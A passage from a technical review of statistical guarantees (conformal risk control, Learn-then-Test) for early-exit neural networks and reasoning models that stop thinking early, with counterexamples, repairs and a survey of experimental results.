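| Wrong, right, right | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
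| Right, right, wrong | 0, 0, 1 | −1, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Wrong, right, wrong | 1, 0, 1 | 0, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Right, wrong, right | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

Absolute error rises whenever a later exit replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The performance gap rises in the same places, because it subtracts the same final loss at every threshold. The lost-correct loss rises only on the last input, where exit 1 and the final exit are right but the middle exit is wrong.

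Because a system with two exits, such as a switch between a fast model and a thinking model, has no middle exit, its lost-correct and disagreement losses are always monotone, and conformal risk control applies without any repair. Networks with more exits may need a repair. For them, the question is whether a monotone risk is enough, meaning that the loss may rise with λ on some inputs as long as the population average does not.

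### Risk curves that rise with λ

The risk is not even guaranteed to be monotone. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* studies language models that receive worked examples with each question, where half of the cases have examples with wrong labels. In those cases, accuracy tends to peak at an intermediate layer and then drop, as Halawi and colleagues found in 2024, because the later layers pick up the false labels. On most of the eight classification tasks, an early-exit model did better than the full model on these misleading inputs over a broad range of thresholds.

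The paper defines the loss as the error of the early-exit system minus the error of the same model without any examples. If no layer reaches the threshold, the system gives the answer it would have given without examples. The risk rises with λ over parts of the range for many of the models and datasets, so the paper uses Learn-then-Test, which does not need a monotone risk.

The experiment shows that such curves occur, but it gives little evidence of how common they are in ordinary use. The researchers corrupted the examples on purpose, and their loss uses a baseline other than the full computation. They also allowed exits only from the middle layer onwards, because earlier layers often assigned high confidence to wrong answers.

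Jazbec and colleagues found that four early-exit networks were generally more accurate at later exits on ordinary images. But the guarantees depend on how the risk changes with the threshold, which accuracy at each exit doesn't directly measure.

### Better exits on average do not make the risk fall

Jazbec and colleagues claim that both kinds of guarantee hold if each exit is at least as good on average as the one before it, a property they call marginal monotonicity. They argue that the true risk then falls as λ rises, and that a monotone risk is enough for conformal risk control and the high-probability rule based on upper confidence bounds.

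A network with three exits shows that the first step fails. Suppose its inputs fall into two groups:

| Share of inputs | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Right, confidence 0.9 | Wrong, confidence 0.99 | Right |
| 80% | Wrong, confidence 0.5 | Right, confidence 0.99 | Right |

Exit 1 is wrong on 80% of inputs, exit 2 on 20% and exit 3 on none, so each exit is more accurate than the last. At λ = 0.8, the 20% of inputs that exit 1 gets right stop there, the other 80% stop at exit 2, and every answer is right. At λ = 0.95, every input stops at exit 2 and the risk is 20%. At λ = 1, every input runs to exit 3 and the risk is zero again.

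The proof goes wrong because raising λ moves to the next exit only the inputs whose confidence lies between the old threshold and the new one. The earlier exit was fairly confident on these inputs and may well have been right. The risk falls only if the later exit is better on average on the inputs that move, and being better on average over all inputs does not guarantee this.

With such a bump, fixed-sequence testing remains safe but uses more computation than necessary, because the search stops at 0.95 and never reaches the safe range below 0.9. With 400 calibration inputs and a target of 5%, a Bonferroni correction over 100 thresholds would find that range, because it tests every threshold and those in the range lose no inputs. Conformal risk control would find it too, because its formula selects the lowest threshold that passes, regardless of failures above it.

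### A monotone risk is not enough for conformal risk control

The second step fails as well. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a counterexample in the appendix to their original paper, and it is easily adapted to an early-exit network. Suppose a network has 20 early exits and a final exit that is always right. Each early exit is wrong on 20% of inputs, independently of the others. Confidence depends only on depth and rises from exit to exit, so at any given threshold, all inputs leave at the same exit. The true risk is 20% at the first 20 thresholds and zero at the last. It never rises with λ, and no exit is worse on average than the one before it.

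With 19 calibration inputs and a target of 10%, conformal risk control allows one lost input, because (1 + 1)/20 is 0.1. An exit with an error rate of 20% loses at most one of 19 inputs with probability

q = 0.8¹⁹ + 19 · 0.2 · 0.8¹⁸ ≈ 8.3%.

The rule deploys the lowest threshold that passes, so it picks an unsafe exit if any of the 20 passes by luck. The exits err independently, which gives it 20 separate chances, and the average risk is

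0.2 · (1 − (1 − q)²⁰) ≈ 0.2 × 82% ≈ 16.5%.

The average risk is more than one and a half times the target even though all the assumptions of the claim hold. Requiring each exit to be strictly better than the last would not make the claim true, because error rates that fall slowly from 20.1% to 19.9% would give almost the same result.

Monotone losses prevent this by removing the extra chances. If exit 20 fails on four calibration inputs, every lower threshold fails on at least those four, so a lower threshold cannot look safe unless exit 20 does too. Real networks probably lie between the two cases, since their exits share layers and tend to fail on the same inputs. If all 20 exits in the example failed on the same inputs, the average risk would be only 1.7%.

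The failure can be much larger in principle. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, but only with an enormous number of thresholds. With error rates of 50% instead of 20%, an exit passes by luck about four times in 100,000, so the network would need about 18,000 exits with independent errors for the rule to have an even chance of choosing one that passed by luck.

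### The step that fails in the proof

In the original proof, the test example's average loss is at most α at λ*, the threshold chosen with that example's losses known. The proof assumes monotone losses, so the same bound holds at the deployed threshold, λ̂_CRC.

Jazbec and colleagues compare true risks instead. Since the deployed threshold is at least as high as λ* and the risk is monotone, they correctly conclude that R(λ̂_CRC) ≤ R(λ*). But they then treat the average of R(λ*) as equal to the test example's average loss at λ*. The two are equal for any threshold chosen without the test example, but λ* depends on that example and tends to be a threshold at which the loss on it is low, whereas R(λ*) is the expected loss on a fresh input that had no part in choosing λ*.

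In the 20-exit example, the two quantities are far apart:

| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Loss of the test example at λ* | 8.0% |
| True risk at the deployed threshold | 16.5% |
| True risk at λ*, on a fresh input | 19.8% |

The comparison of true risks holds, because 16.5% is below 19.8%. The proof needs 16.5% to be at most 8.0%.

Jazbec and colleagues published the paper at NeurIPS in 2024, and no correction seems to have followed. Two of them also co-wrote the work on corrupted contexts, which uses Learn-then-Test because its risks are not monotone. The average risks in the 2024 experiments still stayed within their targets, so the error affects the method's guarantees rather than those results.

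The high-probability part of the claim holds if the risk is monotone. On a fixed grid, it holds even without monotonicity, provided the rule checks the threshold it deploys. In the 20-exit example, the search can reach the other early exits only through exit 20, which passes the check with probability at most δ.

### Making the losses monotone

The simplest repair for conformal risk control replaces each loss with the worst loss at that threshold or any more cautious one:

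ℓ̃(λ) = max{ ℓ(λ′) : λ′ ≥ λ }.

The new loss never rises with λ and is never below the original, so, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, running the usual rule on it also controls the original risk. The operator has to know what every exit would have answered on each calibration input. For a classifier, a single full-depth run on each input gives all of these answers. In the 20-exit example, the repair cuts the average risk from 16.5% to 1.7%, because no exit can pass unless exit 20 does.

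Monotonising the risk can eliminate the computational savings from early exit. In the three-exit example, no input incurs a loss at λ = 0.8, but the monotonised risk there is 20% because the smaller group fails at λ = 0.95. With a target of 10% and plenty of calibration data, the network would run every input to the end.

An operator can bound in advance how much monotonising adds to the measured risk by counting the calibration inputs whose loss rises anywhere on the grid. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and these inputs make up a share v of the calibration set. Monotonising changes only their losses, each by at most 1, so it adds at most v to the measured risk at any threshold. If 1% of inputs ever go from right to wrong as λ rises, monotonising uses up at most one percentage point of the target.

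The same count limits the damage if the operator leaves the loss alone. To see why, replace each loss with its lowest value at λ or any less cautious threshold. This lower version is monotone and never above the original, so the conformal rule would choose a threshold for it no higher than λ̂_CRC. By the usual proof, its average at λ̂_CRC is at most α. The original loss differs from it only on inputs whose loss rises somewhere, and by at most 1. With v now standing for their share of the population,

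E[ R(λ̂_CRC) ] ≤ α + v.

The bound is uninformative for the 20-exit network, where the loss rises at some exit on more than 98% of inputs, but it is reassuring for a network that seldom overthinks.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also propose a milder fix that makes the measured risk monotone instead of the individual losses. This is in effect fixed-sequence testing with a smaller margin. They prove that the average risk is within the target as the calibration set grows without limit, but leave open whether this holds for a finite set.

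### Clipped or signed losses

An operator who controls the performance gap must decide how to handle negative losses, which occur when the early answer beats the final one. For right-or-wrong answers, clipping these losses to zero turns the gap into the lost-correct loss. As the first table showed, this removes every violation in which the final exit is the one that is wrong, but violations at a middle exit remain.

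Clipping also ignores the benefit of exiting early when more computation would have made the answer worse. Suppose that on 400 calibration inputs, early exiting turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. The signed gap is zero, but the clipped risk is 2.5%. Jazbec and colleagues tested both versions on news summaries and found that signed losses saved more computation while still controlling the risk. They say clipping can help when a network's exits do not improve on average, but suggest that removing the superfluous layers may be better.

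For conformal risk control, the additional saving comes with a weaker guarantee because signed losses are more likely to rise with λ. The high-probability rule avoids this trade-off, but it needs a confidence bound that accepts negative losses, so Jazbec and colleagues adapt the betting bound. The gambler's money must never become negative, so for losses between −B and B they limit the stake ν to 1/(2B), or to 1/B if the exits improve on average. The larger limit is safe even without that assumption, because a bet against a risk level m multiplies the money by 1 + ν(m − ℓ) when the loss is ℓ, and this factor cannot be negative if m is at least zero and ν is at most 1/B.

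The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which Learn-then-Test commonly uses, requires losses between 0 and 1. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* keeps negative losses by replacing each loss ℓ with (ℓ + 1)/2 and rescaling the target the same way, so a 5% target becomes 52.5%. Controlling the rescaled risk is equivalent to controlling the original. At a 5% target, the model evaluated 53% fewer layers with rescaling than with clipping, which sets negative losses to zero, on average over the classification tasks, and up to 81.8% fewer on a question-answering task.

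Those gains depend on how many losses are negative. Helpful examples often made the model better than its baseline, so the average loss was well below the target. Rescaling does badly when most losses are zero. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound uses only the average, so when the rescaled average is near one half, it allows for as much variance as a coin flip. With 400 inputs, a target of 5% and δ = 5%, a threshold passes only if the early answers are at least six percentage points better than the final ones on the calibration set. The system with ten losses and ten gains would fail this test, although it passes with clipping. Clipping or the betting bound is a better choice when few losses are expected to be negative.

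### Correcting the target instead

Two papers from 2026 leave the loss unchanged and lower the target. Angelopoulos starts from the gap that made the proof fail. He calls a rule β-stable relative to a reference rule if its average loss on examples not used to choose its threshold differs by at most β from the reference rule's average loss on examples that were used to choose the reference rule's threshold. In the 20-exit network these averages are 16.5% and 8.0%, so β is 8.5 percentage points. With monotone losses, β is zero. If the reference rule's average loss is at most α − β, the deployed rule's average loss is at most α.

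The operator does not know β but can estimate it by resampling. For each of many resamples, they draw n + 1 examples from the calibration set with replacement. They leave out each example in turn, choose the threshold using the other n, and record the loss on the omitted example. They then compare the average of these losses with the average loss when the threshold is chosen using all n + 1 examples. They subtract the resulting estimate of β from the target.

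Angelopoulos tried this on the images of gut polyps, using 500 calibration images and a new loss, the share of marked pixels that do not belong to a polyp. This loss is not monotone, but the estimate of β was only 0.00007, and the corrected and uncorrected rules gave almost identical results. He does not prove that the resampling estimate is reliable and leaves that to future work.

Smoothness explains the small correction. Removing one example changes the measured risk by at most 1/(n + 1). If the risk curve crosses the target with slope s, the threshold therefore moves by at most 1/(s(n + 1)). If no loss changes by more than K per unit of λ, the excess risk is at most

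K / (s(n + 1)).

This shrinks as fast as the ordinary conformal margin. It also requires that the measured risk not be close to the target at any much lower threshold. Otherwise, removing one example could move the chosen threshold a long way.

Early-exit losses do not meet the smoothness condition because an input stays at one exit until λ passes its confidence there, and then its loss jumps. Angelopoulos notes that randomness can smooth such losses. An operator could, for instance, draw each input's threshold at random from a window 0.05 wide, so that no expected loss changes by more than 20 per unit of λ. But with 1,000 calibration inputs and a slope of 0.5, the bound on the excess would still be four percentage points.

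For losses with no such structure, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, bound the excess by treating the choice as a search among m thresholds. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, the examples are independent and the most cautious setting has a true risk of at most α, the ordinary conformal rule exceeds its target on average by at most

D = √( ln(2m) / (2n) ) + 1 / ( 2√(2n ln(2m)) ).

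For 100 thresholds, D is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 calibration inputs, 1.8 with 10,000 and 0.6 with 100,000. Angelopoulos's general bound for a grid has nearly the same rate but is looser, at about 7.5 points with 1,000 inputs. To keep the original target exactly, the operator runs the rule at α − D, and the most cautious setting must also meet this lower target. Relative losses meet this condition whenever α − D is not negative, because they are zero at full computation.

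Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that the rate √(ln m / n) cannot be improved for this rule without further assumptions. The 20-exit network shows roughly how the damage shrinks with more calibration inputs. With 19 inputs, the worst shared error rate for the early exits is about 19%, which gives an average risk of 16.7%. With 199 inputs, the worst shared error rate is about 12%, and the average risk is 11.7%.

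The same researchers compared the repairs over 3,000 random splits in an object-detection experiment with 2,500 calibration images, 200 thresholds and a target of 33%.

| Rule | Splits above the target | Average number of detections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal rule | 48% | 5.1 |
| Monotonised losses | 2% | 12.6 |
| Target lowered by D | 1% | 8.7 |

The ordinary rule's average risk was close to the target, and a conformal rule exceeds its target in nearly half of calibration draws even with monotone losses, so the 48% does not show that the rule failed. The table is better evidence of how many additional detections the repairs require. Lowering the target by D required fewer than monotonising the losses. However, D is about 3.7 points here, which gives a corrected target of 29%, and even the most cautious setting had a measured risk of about 32%, so the condition for an exact guarantee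 probably did not hold.

For early exits, fixed-sequence testing can be less conservative than either correction, even for an operator who only wants a guarantee on average. Suppose the loss is lost-correct, the target is 5%, and there are 10,000 calibration inputs and 100 thresholds. Lowering the target by D leaves 3.2%, which allows 320 lost inputs. The operator could instead use fixed-sequence testing to certify a risk of 4.5% with a failure probability of 0.5%. The average risk is then at most 0.995 × 4.5% + 0.5%, or just under 5%, and the exact binomial test allows almost 400 lost inputs. The corrected conformal rule still has an advantage when the risk curve has a large bump, because it can select a safe threshold beyond the bump.

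## What have experiments on early-exit networks found?

Expectation guarantees for early exits slightly predate conformal risk control. In *Consistent Accelerated Inference via Confident Adaptive Transformers*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2021) added a classifier after each layer of Albert-xlarge, a 24-layer language model. They used conformal prediction to bound the probability that the early answer differs from the full model's.

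### Agreement with the full model

In these networks, a second small classifier at each layer produces the confidence score by predicting whether the early answer will match the final one. For each calibration input, the method finds the layers whose answers differ from the final answer and records the highest confidence score among them. An exit threshold at least that high prevents the network from stopping at any of these layers. The deployed threshold is the conformal quantile of the recorded values.

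Taking the highest value also prevents the loss from rising with λ, because the loss is in effect 1 if any disagreeing layer has a confidence above λ. This loss is a little stricter than the monotonised loss because it also counts disagreeing layers that the network never stops at.

The researchers averaged results over 25 random splits of the held-out data, using 80% for calibration and 20% for testing. This gave at least 4,000 calibration examples for each of three classification tasks and between 1,100 and 1,200 for the fourth task. The fourth task scores how similar two sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5, and two scores agree if they are within 0.5. The table shows the results for a target of 10%.

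| Task | Measured disagreement | Average layers, of 24 | Running time, as share of full model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 5.6% | 9.0 | 55% |
| Fact verification | 6.2% | 15.3 | 87% |
| Topic of news articles | 5.7% | 8.4 | 51% |
| Sentence similarity | 7.4% | 17.3 | 98% |

The measured disagreement is well below 10%, probably because the method discards calibration inputs on which every layer agrees with the final layer. The 10% limit then applies only to the harder inputs that remain. An operator could keep the easy inputs, count their loss as zero, and get a lower threshold with the same guarantee.

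The last two columns differ because the added classifiers take time. A layer takes 0.85 milliseconds and its two classifiers together take 0.31, so the network saves time only if it exits before layer 17.6 on average. On sentence similarity, the network skipped 28% of the layers but saved about 2% of the time.

Schuster and colleagues also tried calibrating each layer separately, with a union bound over the layers. At a 5% target, the model then used an average of 15.7 layers on film reviews, compared with 10.8 under the shared threshold.

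### From single answers to whole texts

In 2022, Schuster and colleagues extended the approach to generated text with Confident Adaptive Language Modeling (CALM). The network decides at every token whether to exit, but the loss measures the quality of the whole output, so each prompt counts as one example. CALM uses Learn-then-Test with fixed-sequence testing over thresholds 0.05 apart. This gives it a high-probability guarantee, with a failure probability of 5%.

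An error near the start of a text affects more of what follows than one near the end. CALM can therefore lower its threshold as the text grows, along an exponential curve fixed in advance. The curve depends on a single number, λ, so the operator still tests one sequence of candidate values.

The experiments used an eight-layer version of the language model T5, with 50 random splits per setting. Jazbec and colleagues report a calibration set size of about 8,000. The loss in the table below is the drop in quality relative to the full model, measured against reference texts. Confidence is the margin between the two most probable tokens.

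| Task | Layers at 2% target, of 8 | Speed-up | Layers at 5% target | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 3.75 | 1.96× | 1.73 | 3.53× |
| English–French translation | 3.19 | 2.10× | 1.96 | 2.73× |
| Answering questions about a passage | 1.65 | 1.63× | 1.65 | 1.63× |

Requiring agreement with the full model's wording was much more restrictive. With average dissimilarity limited to 10%, summaries needed 5.73 layers and the speed-up fell to 1.41×.

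The speed-ups were measured from running times on one type of chip, with one prompt at a time, and do not imply that the network did less arithmetic. To measure its confidence, the network has to compute probabilities for 32,128 possible tokens at every layer it visits. For summaries at the 5% target, this doubled the arithmetic per token in the part of the network that writes the text, even though generation was 3.5 times faster. An operator who pays for energy might prefer CALM's small exit classifier, which reduced both time and arithmetic in that setting.

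When CALM measured confidence by how little the internal state changed between layers, summaries at the 2% target used 7.97 of the eight layers.

### The two guarantees side by side

The most direct comparison comes from Jazbec and colleagues, who ran both conformal risk control and the high-probability upper-bound rule on the same networks. They tested four early-exit image classifiers on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. They set the failure probability to 10% and used 100 random splits into calibration and test images. The table gives the percentage of layers saved, averaged over the four networks.

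| Controlled risk and target | Calibration images | Expectation guarantee | High-probability guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance gap, 5% | 100 | 61.4% | 46.0% |
| Performance gap, 5% | 1,000 | 64.0% | 59.7% |
| Performance gap, 1% | 100 | 46.5% | 0% |
| Performance gap, 1% | 1,000 | 49.5% | 38.0% |
| Disagreement, 5% | 100 | 51.0% | 38.2% |
| Disagreement, 5% | 1,000 | 52.2% | 49.9% |
| Disagreement, 1% | 100 | 34.1% | 0% |
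| Disagreement, 1% | 1,000 | 38.5% | 31.0% |

With 100 images and a 5% performance gap, savings were about 15 percentage points lower under the high-probability guarantee than under the weaker expectation guarantee. With 1,000 images, the difference was about four points. Going from 100 to 1,000 images raised savings by almost 14 points under the high-probability guarantee, but by less than three under the expectation guarantee.

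The number of errors that each guarantee tolerates explains the pattern. For disagreement at a 5% target, conformal risk control allows 4 errors in 100 inputs or 49 in 1,000. An exact binomial test with a 10% failure probability allows 1 in 100 or 40 in 1,000. (The experiments used the betting bound, which is usually slightly looser for right-or-wrong losses.)

With a 1% risk target and 100 calibration images, the high-probability rule saved no layers. When the loss was disagreement with the full network, a tighter bound would not have helped. A network that disagrees with its full version on just over 1% of inputs shows no disagreement in about 37% of samples of this size, so even a sample with no disagreement is weak evidence that the target is met. Certifying any early exit would take at least 230 images. The expectation rule saved 34% of the layers, but based on the same weak evidence.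 If the loss were monotone, that rule's true risk would exceed 1% in up to 37% of calibration draws.

### Segmentation, text, image generation and speculative decoding

The same paper applies the high-probability rule, calibrated on 400 images, to a network with four exits that assigns a category to every pixel of a street scene. At a 5% target for the loss of overlap with the correct segmentation, the network saved between 34% and 37% of its layers, depending on how it combined the confidence of individual pixels into one score for the image. The choice of score mattered more at a 1% target, where the network saved no layers with one score and up to 10% with the score of the least confident patch.

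On scenes from a video game, the savings reached 75% at the 5% target. This is the most that a network with four equally spaced exits can save, and it means that every image left at the first exit. After fine-tuning, the later exits were hardly better than the first, so the limit on the performance gap was easy to meet and the savings are little evidence of the network's quality.

For summarisation and question answering, Jazbec and colleagues used CALM's exit mechanism on a larger T5 (770 million parameters) with only 100 or 1,000 calibration examples. Conformal risk control saved the most computation, followed by the upper-bound rule and then CALM's own calibration procedure. The differences were largest with 100 examples.

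They also tested a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many steps and can exit early at each step. The loss was the perceptual difference from the full model's image. With 500 calibration examples, the average test risk stayed within the target under both guarantees, on pictures of faces and on small images of objects. They also calibrated the rollback threshold of Big Little Decoder on German–English translation, again with 500 examples. With either of their rules, the model translated more sentences per second than with Learn-then-Test at the same target.

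The upper-bound rule and Learn-then-Test search the thresholds in the same order, so their results differ because of the loss and the bound. To separate these two effects on news summaries, Jazbec and colleagues clipped negative losses for their own upper-bound rule, as Learn-then-Test does. Their rule then saved less compute than before, but still more than Learn-then-Test. The remaining difference probably comes from the betting bound, and perhaps a little from the extra grid step in their printed formula.

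### How to check each guarantee

Researchers check an expectation guarantee by splitting the data at random many times, each time calibrating on one part and measuring the risk on the other. The average risk over the splits should be at most α, apart from sampling error. A small test set makes each measurement noisy but does not bias the average.

The same average is a poor check of a high-probability guarantee. A rule could have a true risk of 3% in 80% of calibration draws and 10% in the other 20%. Its average risk would be 4.4%, below a target of 5%, but its risk would exceed the target in 20% of draws, twice what a failure probability of δ = 10% allows. To check the guarantee, researchers have to compare δ with the share of splits in which the risk exceeds the target.

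Counting the splits in which measured test risk exceeds the target is reliable only if the test sets are large. CALM's experiments used four times as many examples for calibration as for testing. Suppose there are 8,000 calibration examples and 2,000 test examples, with a binary monotone loss, a 5% risk target and a 5% failure probability. The exact binomial rule would choose a threshold with a true risk above 5% in at most one split in 20, but the measured test risk would exceed 5% in about one split in five, mostly because of noise in the test set. A researcher can reduce this noise by testing on many more examples than the calibration set contains, or account for it by calculating how many measured violations it should produce.

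Experiments also need many splits, because a rule that fails exactly 10% of the time still has about a 7% chance of producing 15 or more violations in 100 independent trials.

| Work | Guarantee | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Confident Adaptive Transformers (2021) | Expectation | Mean over 25 splits, with the 16th to 84th percentiles |
| CALM (2022) | High-probability | Mean over 50 splits, with the standard deviation |
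| Jazbec and colleagues (2024) | Both | Mean over 100 splits, with the standard deviation in some figures |
| Corrupted contexts (2025) | High-probability | Mean over 100 runs, with the standard error |

The published averages therefore test the expectation guarantees directly, but the other guarantees only indirectly. None of these papers reports the share of splits above the target as its main check, though a standard deviation allows a rough estimate of it. If the results follow a normal curve, the mean must be about 1.3 standard deviations below the target for the failure probability to be 10%. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* gives a standard error, which is easier to misread. Over 100 runs it is only a tenth of the standard deviation, so a narrow band around the mean does not show that individual calibrations kept the risk below the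 target.

Even a complete count of how often the measured risk exceeds the target would mainly test the implementation. With random splits and a monotone right-or-wrong loss that drops at a different threshold for each example, the sizes of the calibration and test sets determine that frequency. A surprising count would point to a programming error or a non-monotone loss. The compute savings are more informative because theory cannot predict them, but they come from fairly small models. The largest, used in the corrupted-context experiments, were language models of seven and eight billion parameters.

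### Later comparisons

In *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit*, Habib and Shihab (2026) compare several calibrated early-exit methods on four language tasks, with two networks for each. Their own method returns a set of labels instead of one answer, and the network stops when the set is small enough to act on. The obvious version calibrates a 90% prediction set at every exit and returns the first one that is small enough. The returned set contained the correct label only 81.4% of the time, because the network tends to stop at exits where the set is small by mistake.

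The repair resembles the one from 2021. For each label, the method takes the worst score at any exit so far and calibrates a single cutoff for the worst score over all exits. Every set that the network can return then contains the set it would have returned at full depth, so stopping early cannot reduce coverage. Habib and Shihab measured these averages at a 90% target:

| Method | Measured coverage or validity | Running time, as share of full model's |
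|---|---|---|
| Separate calibration at each exit | 81.4% | 51% |
| Separate calibration with a union bound | 95.4% | 79% |
| One cutoff for the worst score | 90.1% | 71% |
| Risk control from Jazbec and colleagues | 90.0% | 67% |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others because its method returns single answers and controls a different risk. One of the full networks classified only 69.7% of its inputs correctly, so the 90% is presumably relative to the full network rather than plain accuracy. Among other recent systems, *SAFE-KD* (2026) calibrates each exit separately, and *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) learns the threshold by trial and error.

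Habib and Shihab also report how much coverage varies between calibration draws. With 100 calibration examples, the standard deviation was 2.8 percentage points and the worst draw covered 84.1% of labels. With 1,500 examples, the standard deviation was 0.6 points and the worst draw covered 88.8%. The beta distribution predicts standard deviations of about 3.0 and 0.8 points.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) reports that a reasoning model with an expectation guarantee exceeded both of its targets for wrong answers in 37% of 5,000 random splits. The two error rates had a correlation of 0.83, so a calibration set that led the model to exceed one target usually led it to exceed the other too.

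## What have experiments on reasoning models that stop thinking early found?

A reasoning model has no built-in exits, so researchers create them by interrupting its chain of thought. Dong and colleagues copy the reasoning written so far, add the marker that closes it and the words "Final answer:", and let the model complete the line. The token probabilities of this provisional answer provide a confidence signal. If the signal is below the exit threshold λ, the original chain continues. With 14 such checkpoints between 0 and 12,288 tokens, a chain of thought works like an early-exit network with up to 15 exits.

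The interruptions add little computation if the server keeps the earlier reasoning in memory. Provisional answers averaged 4 to 11 tokens, and asking for one at every checkpoint added between 0.8% and 7.2% to the reasoning tokens. Wang and colleagues check more often, after every paragraph. One of their signals measures only how uncertain the model is about the first token of a provisional answer, so the model doesn't have to generate the answer. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, read the model's internal state instead and ask for an answer only when they stop the reasoning.

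| Study | What decides whether to stop | Loss | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Predicted chance that the answer will not change | Error of that prediction | Learn-then-Test with a binomial p-value |
| *PAC Reasoning* | Uncertainty of a fast model's answer | Lost-correct, or distance between two texts | Upper confidence bound from a normal approximation |
| Wang and colleagues | Confidence, entropy, internal state or token count | Wrong early answers, and giving up too soon | Upper confidence bound from Hoeffding's inequality |
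| Dong and colleagues | A classifier that reads provisional answers, or a token budget | Lost-correct | Learn-then-Test with an exact binomial p-value |

All four studies aim for a high-probability guarantee. Wang and colleagues call their method Conformal Thinking, but it does not use conformal risk control. The term "conformal risk control" is often used loosely. For example, *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it as a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and then calibrates its early exits with Learn-then-Test.

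### Predicting whether the answer will change

Wu and colleagues divide a chain into steps at paragraphs that contain "wait" or "but", where the model often reconsiders. They average the model's internal state over each step and train linear classifiers on these averages. One classifier predicts whether an answer given at that step would be correct, and another predicts whether it would match the answer at the end of the chain. A third predicts whether the step attempts an answer without adding anything new.

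In one example, the model first reached the correct answer at step 38 of 48, when the predicted chance of a match was 0.72. The prediction fell to 0.48 by step 40 as the model began to double-check, then rose to 0.985 at step 41 when the model returned to the same answer. A threshold of 0.7 applied to these values would have stopped the chain at step 38, and a threshold of 0.9 would have stopped it at step 41. The actual method reacts more slowly because it averages predictions over ten steps.

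The researchers used 1,000 difficult mathematics and science questions with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. They trained the classifiers on 500 questions, calibrated on 450 and tested on 50. With three language models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, the method removed between 50% and 60% of the thinking tokens with little effect on accuracy. On three other benchmarks, it removed at most 20%.

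The classifier for correctness was overconfident. It was trained on questions that the model could eventually answer, but the test set included some that it could not. Even the full chain gets those questions wrong, so no threshold is certain to be safe. The classifier for matching answers avoids this problem because it compares early answers with the full chain's answer, which always matches itself. It can also be calibrated without correct answers, and its measured error stayed below the target when the target was under 10%.

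The study gives only weak evidence that the guarantee holds, partly because 50 test questions are too few. If the true risk were 5%, a test of this size would have two or three errors on average, and about 8% of such tests would have none. The researchers also split the questions in dataset order instead of at random, so the calibration and test questions are exchangeable only if that order was arbitrary.

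The test as printed has two other problems. It uses a single number as both the risk target and the failure probability, so at the loosest setting, 0.5, it allows an average loss of 50% and accepts a 50% chance of exceeding that. It also uses a binomial p-value, which is exact only for right-or-wrong losses, but its loss is graded. For example, if the system stops when the predicted chance of a match is 0.9, the loss is 0.1 if the answers match and 0.9 if they do not. An operator could instead use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound or count mismatches.

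### Deciding whether to think at all

*PAC Reasoning* switches between a fast model and a thinking model instead of stopping a chain of thought early. The main experiments used two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and measured uncertainty as one minus the average probability of the tokens in the fast model's answer. The allowed failure probability was 5%. The table shows averages over 100 repetitions, with standard deviations in brackets.

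| Task | Target | Measured loss | Sent to the thinking model | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 3% | 2.1% (1.3) | 21% (18) | 38% (23) |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 8% | 6.2% (1.8) | 23% (7) | 23% (9) |

The savings varied widely between repetitions, especially in mathematics. An operator who calibrates once might save more than half of the tokens or hardly any.

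The average losses are below their targets, but the guarantee applies to individual repetitions. If the results follow a normal curve, the measured loss exceeded the target in about 16% of repetitions on the puzzles and 23% on mathematics. Noise from the test questions explains part of this, and the method's margin probably explains some of the rest.

The margin is too small because repeated draws from the calibration pool add no new problems. From a pool of n problems, the method makes 2n draws, runs the thinking model on each with probability one half, and doubles the observed losses to compensate. For a small risk p, the variance of the resulting average is about 2p/(2n), or p/n. This includes only the noise from drawing from the pool. The pool is itself a sample from the population, which adds another p/n. The true standard error is therefore about √2 times the one in the bound, and a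 nominal failure probability of 5% becomes about 12%. The paper acknowledges that a valid bound must cover both sources of noise. An operator who can run the thinking model on every calibration problem can use the exact binomial test instead, which avoids this error.

Some uncalibrated alternatives saved more tokens than the calibrated switch. A trained router, which sends each prompt to one of the two models, saved 75% of the tokens in mathematics, but its loss was 4.4% against the 3% target. On the puzzles it saved 40%, compared with 23% for the calibrated switch, and its loss of 7.8% was just within the target for that task. The fixed uncertainty threshold of 0.05 wasted tokens on the puzzles but saved 44% in mathematics with a loss of 1.8%. An operator could not have known in advance which task such a threshold would suit.

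Open-ended writing has no correct answer to check, so the loss is the distance between numerical representations of the two models' texts. On Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user requests, the average loss was about 0.06 against a target of 0.08, and the switch saved about 40% of the tokens. The effect on users is unclear, because two texts can be close by this measure even if one contains a serious mistake.

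### Giving up on questions that the model cannot solve

A rule that stops when the model is confident saves little compute on questions the model cannot solve, because its confidence may never reach the threshold. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second, lower threshold. The model stops and answers if its confidence reaches the upper threshold, and stops and abstains if its confidence is below the lower one.

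A constant lower threshold would end many chains at the start, when confidence is naturally low. Theirs rises with the number of tokens used, ω:

λ₋(ω) = l + (u − l) / (1 + exp(−c(ω − sB))),

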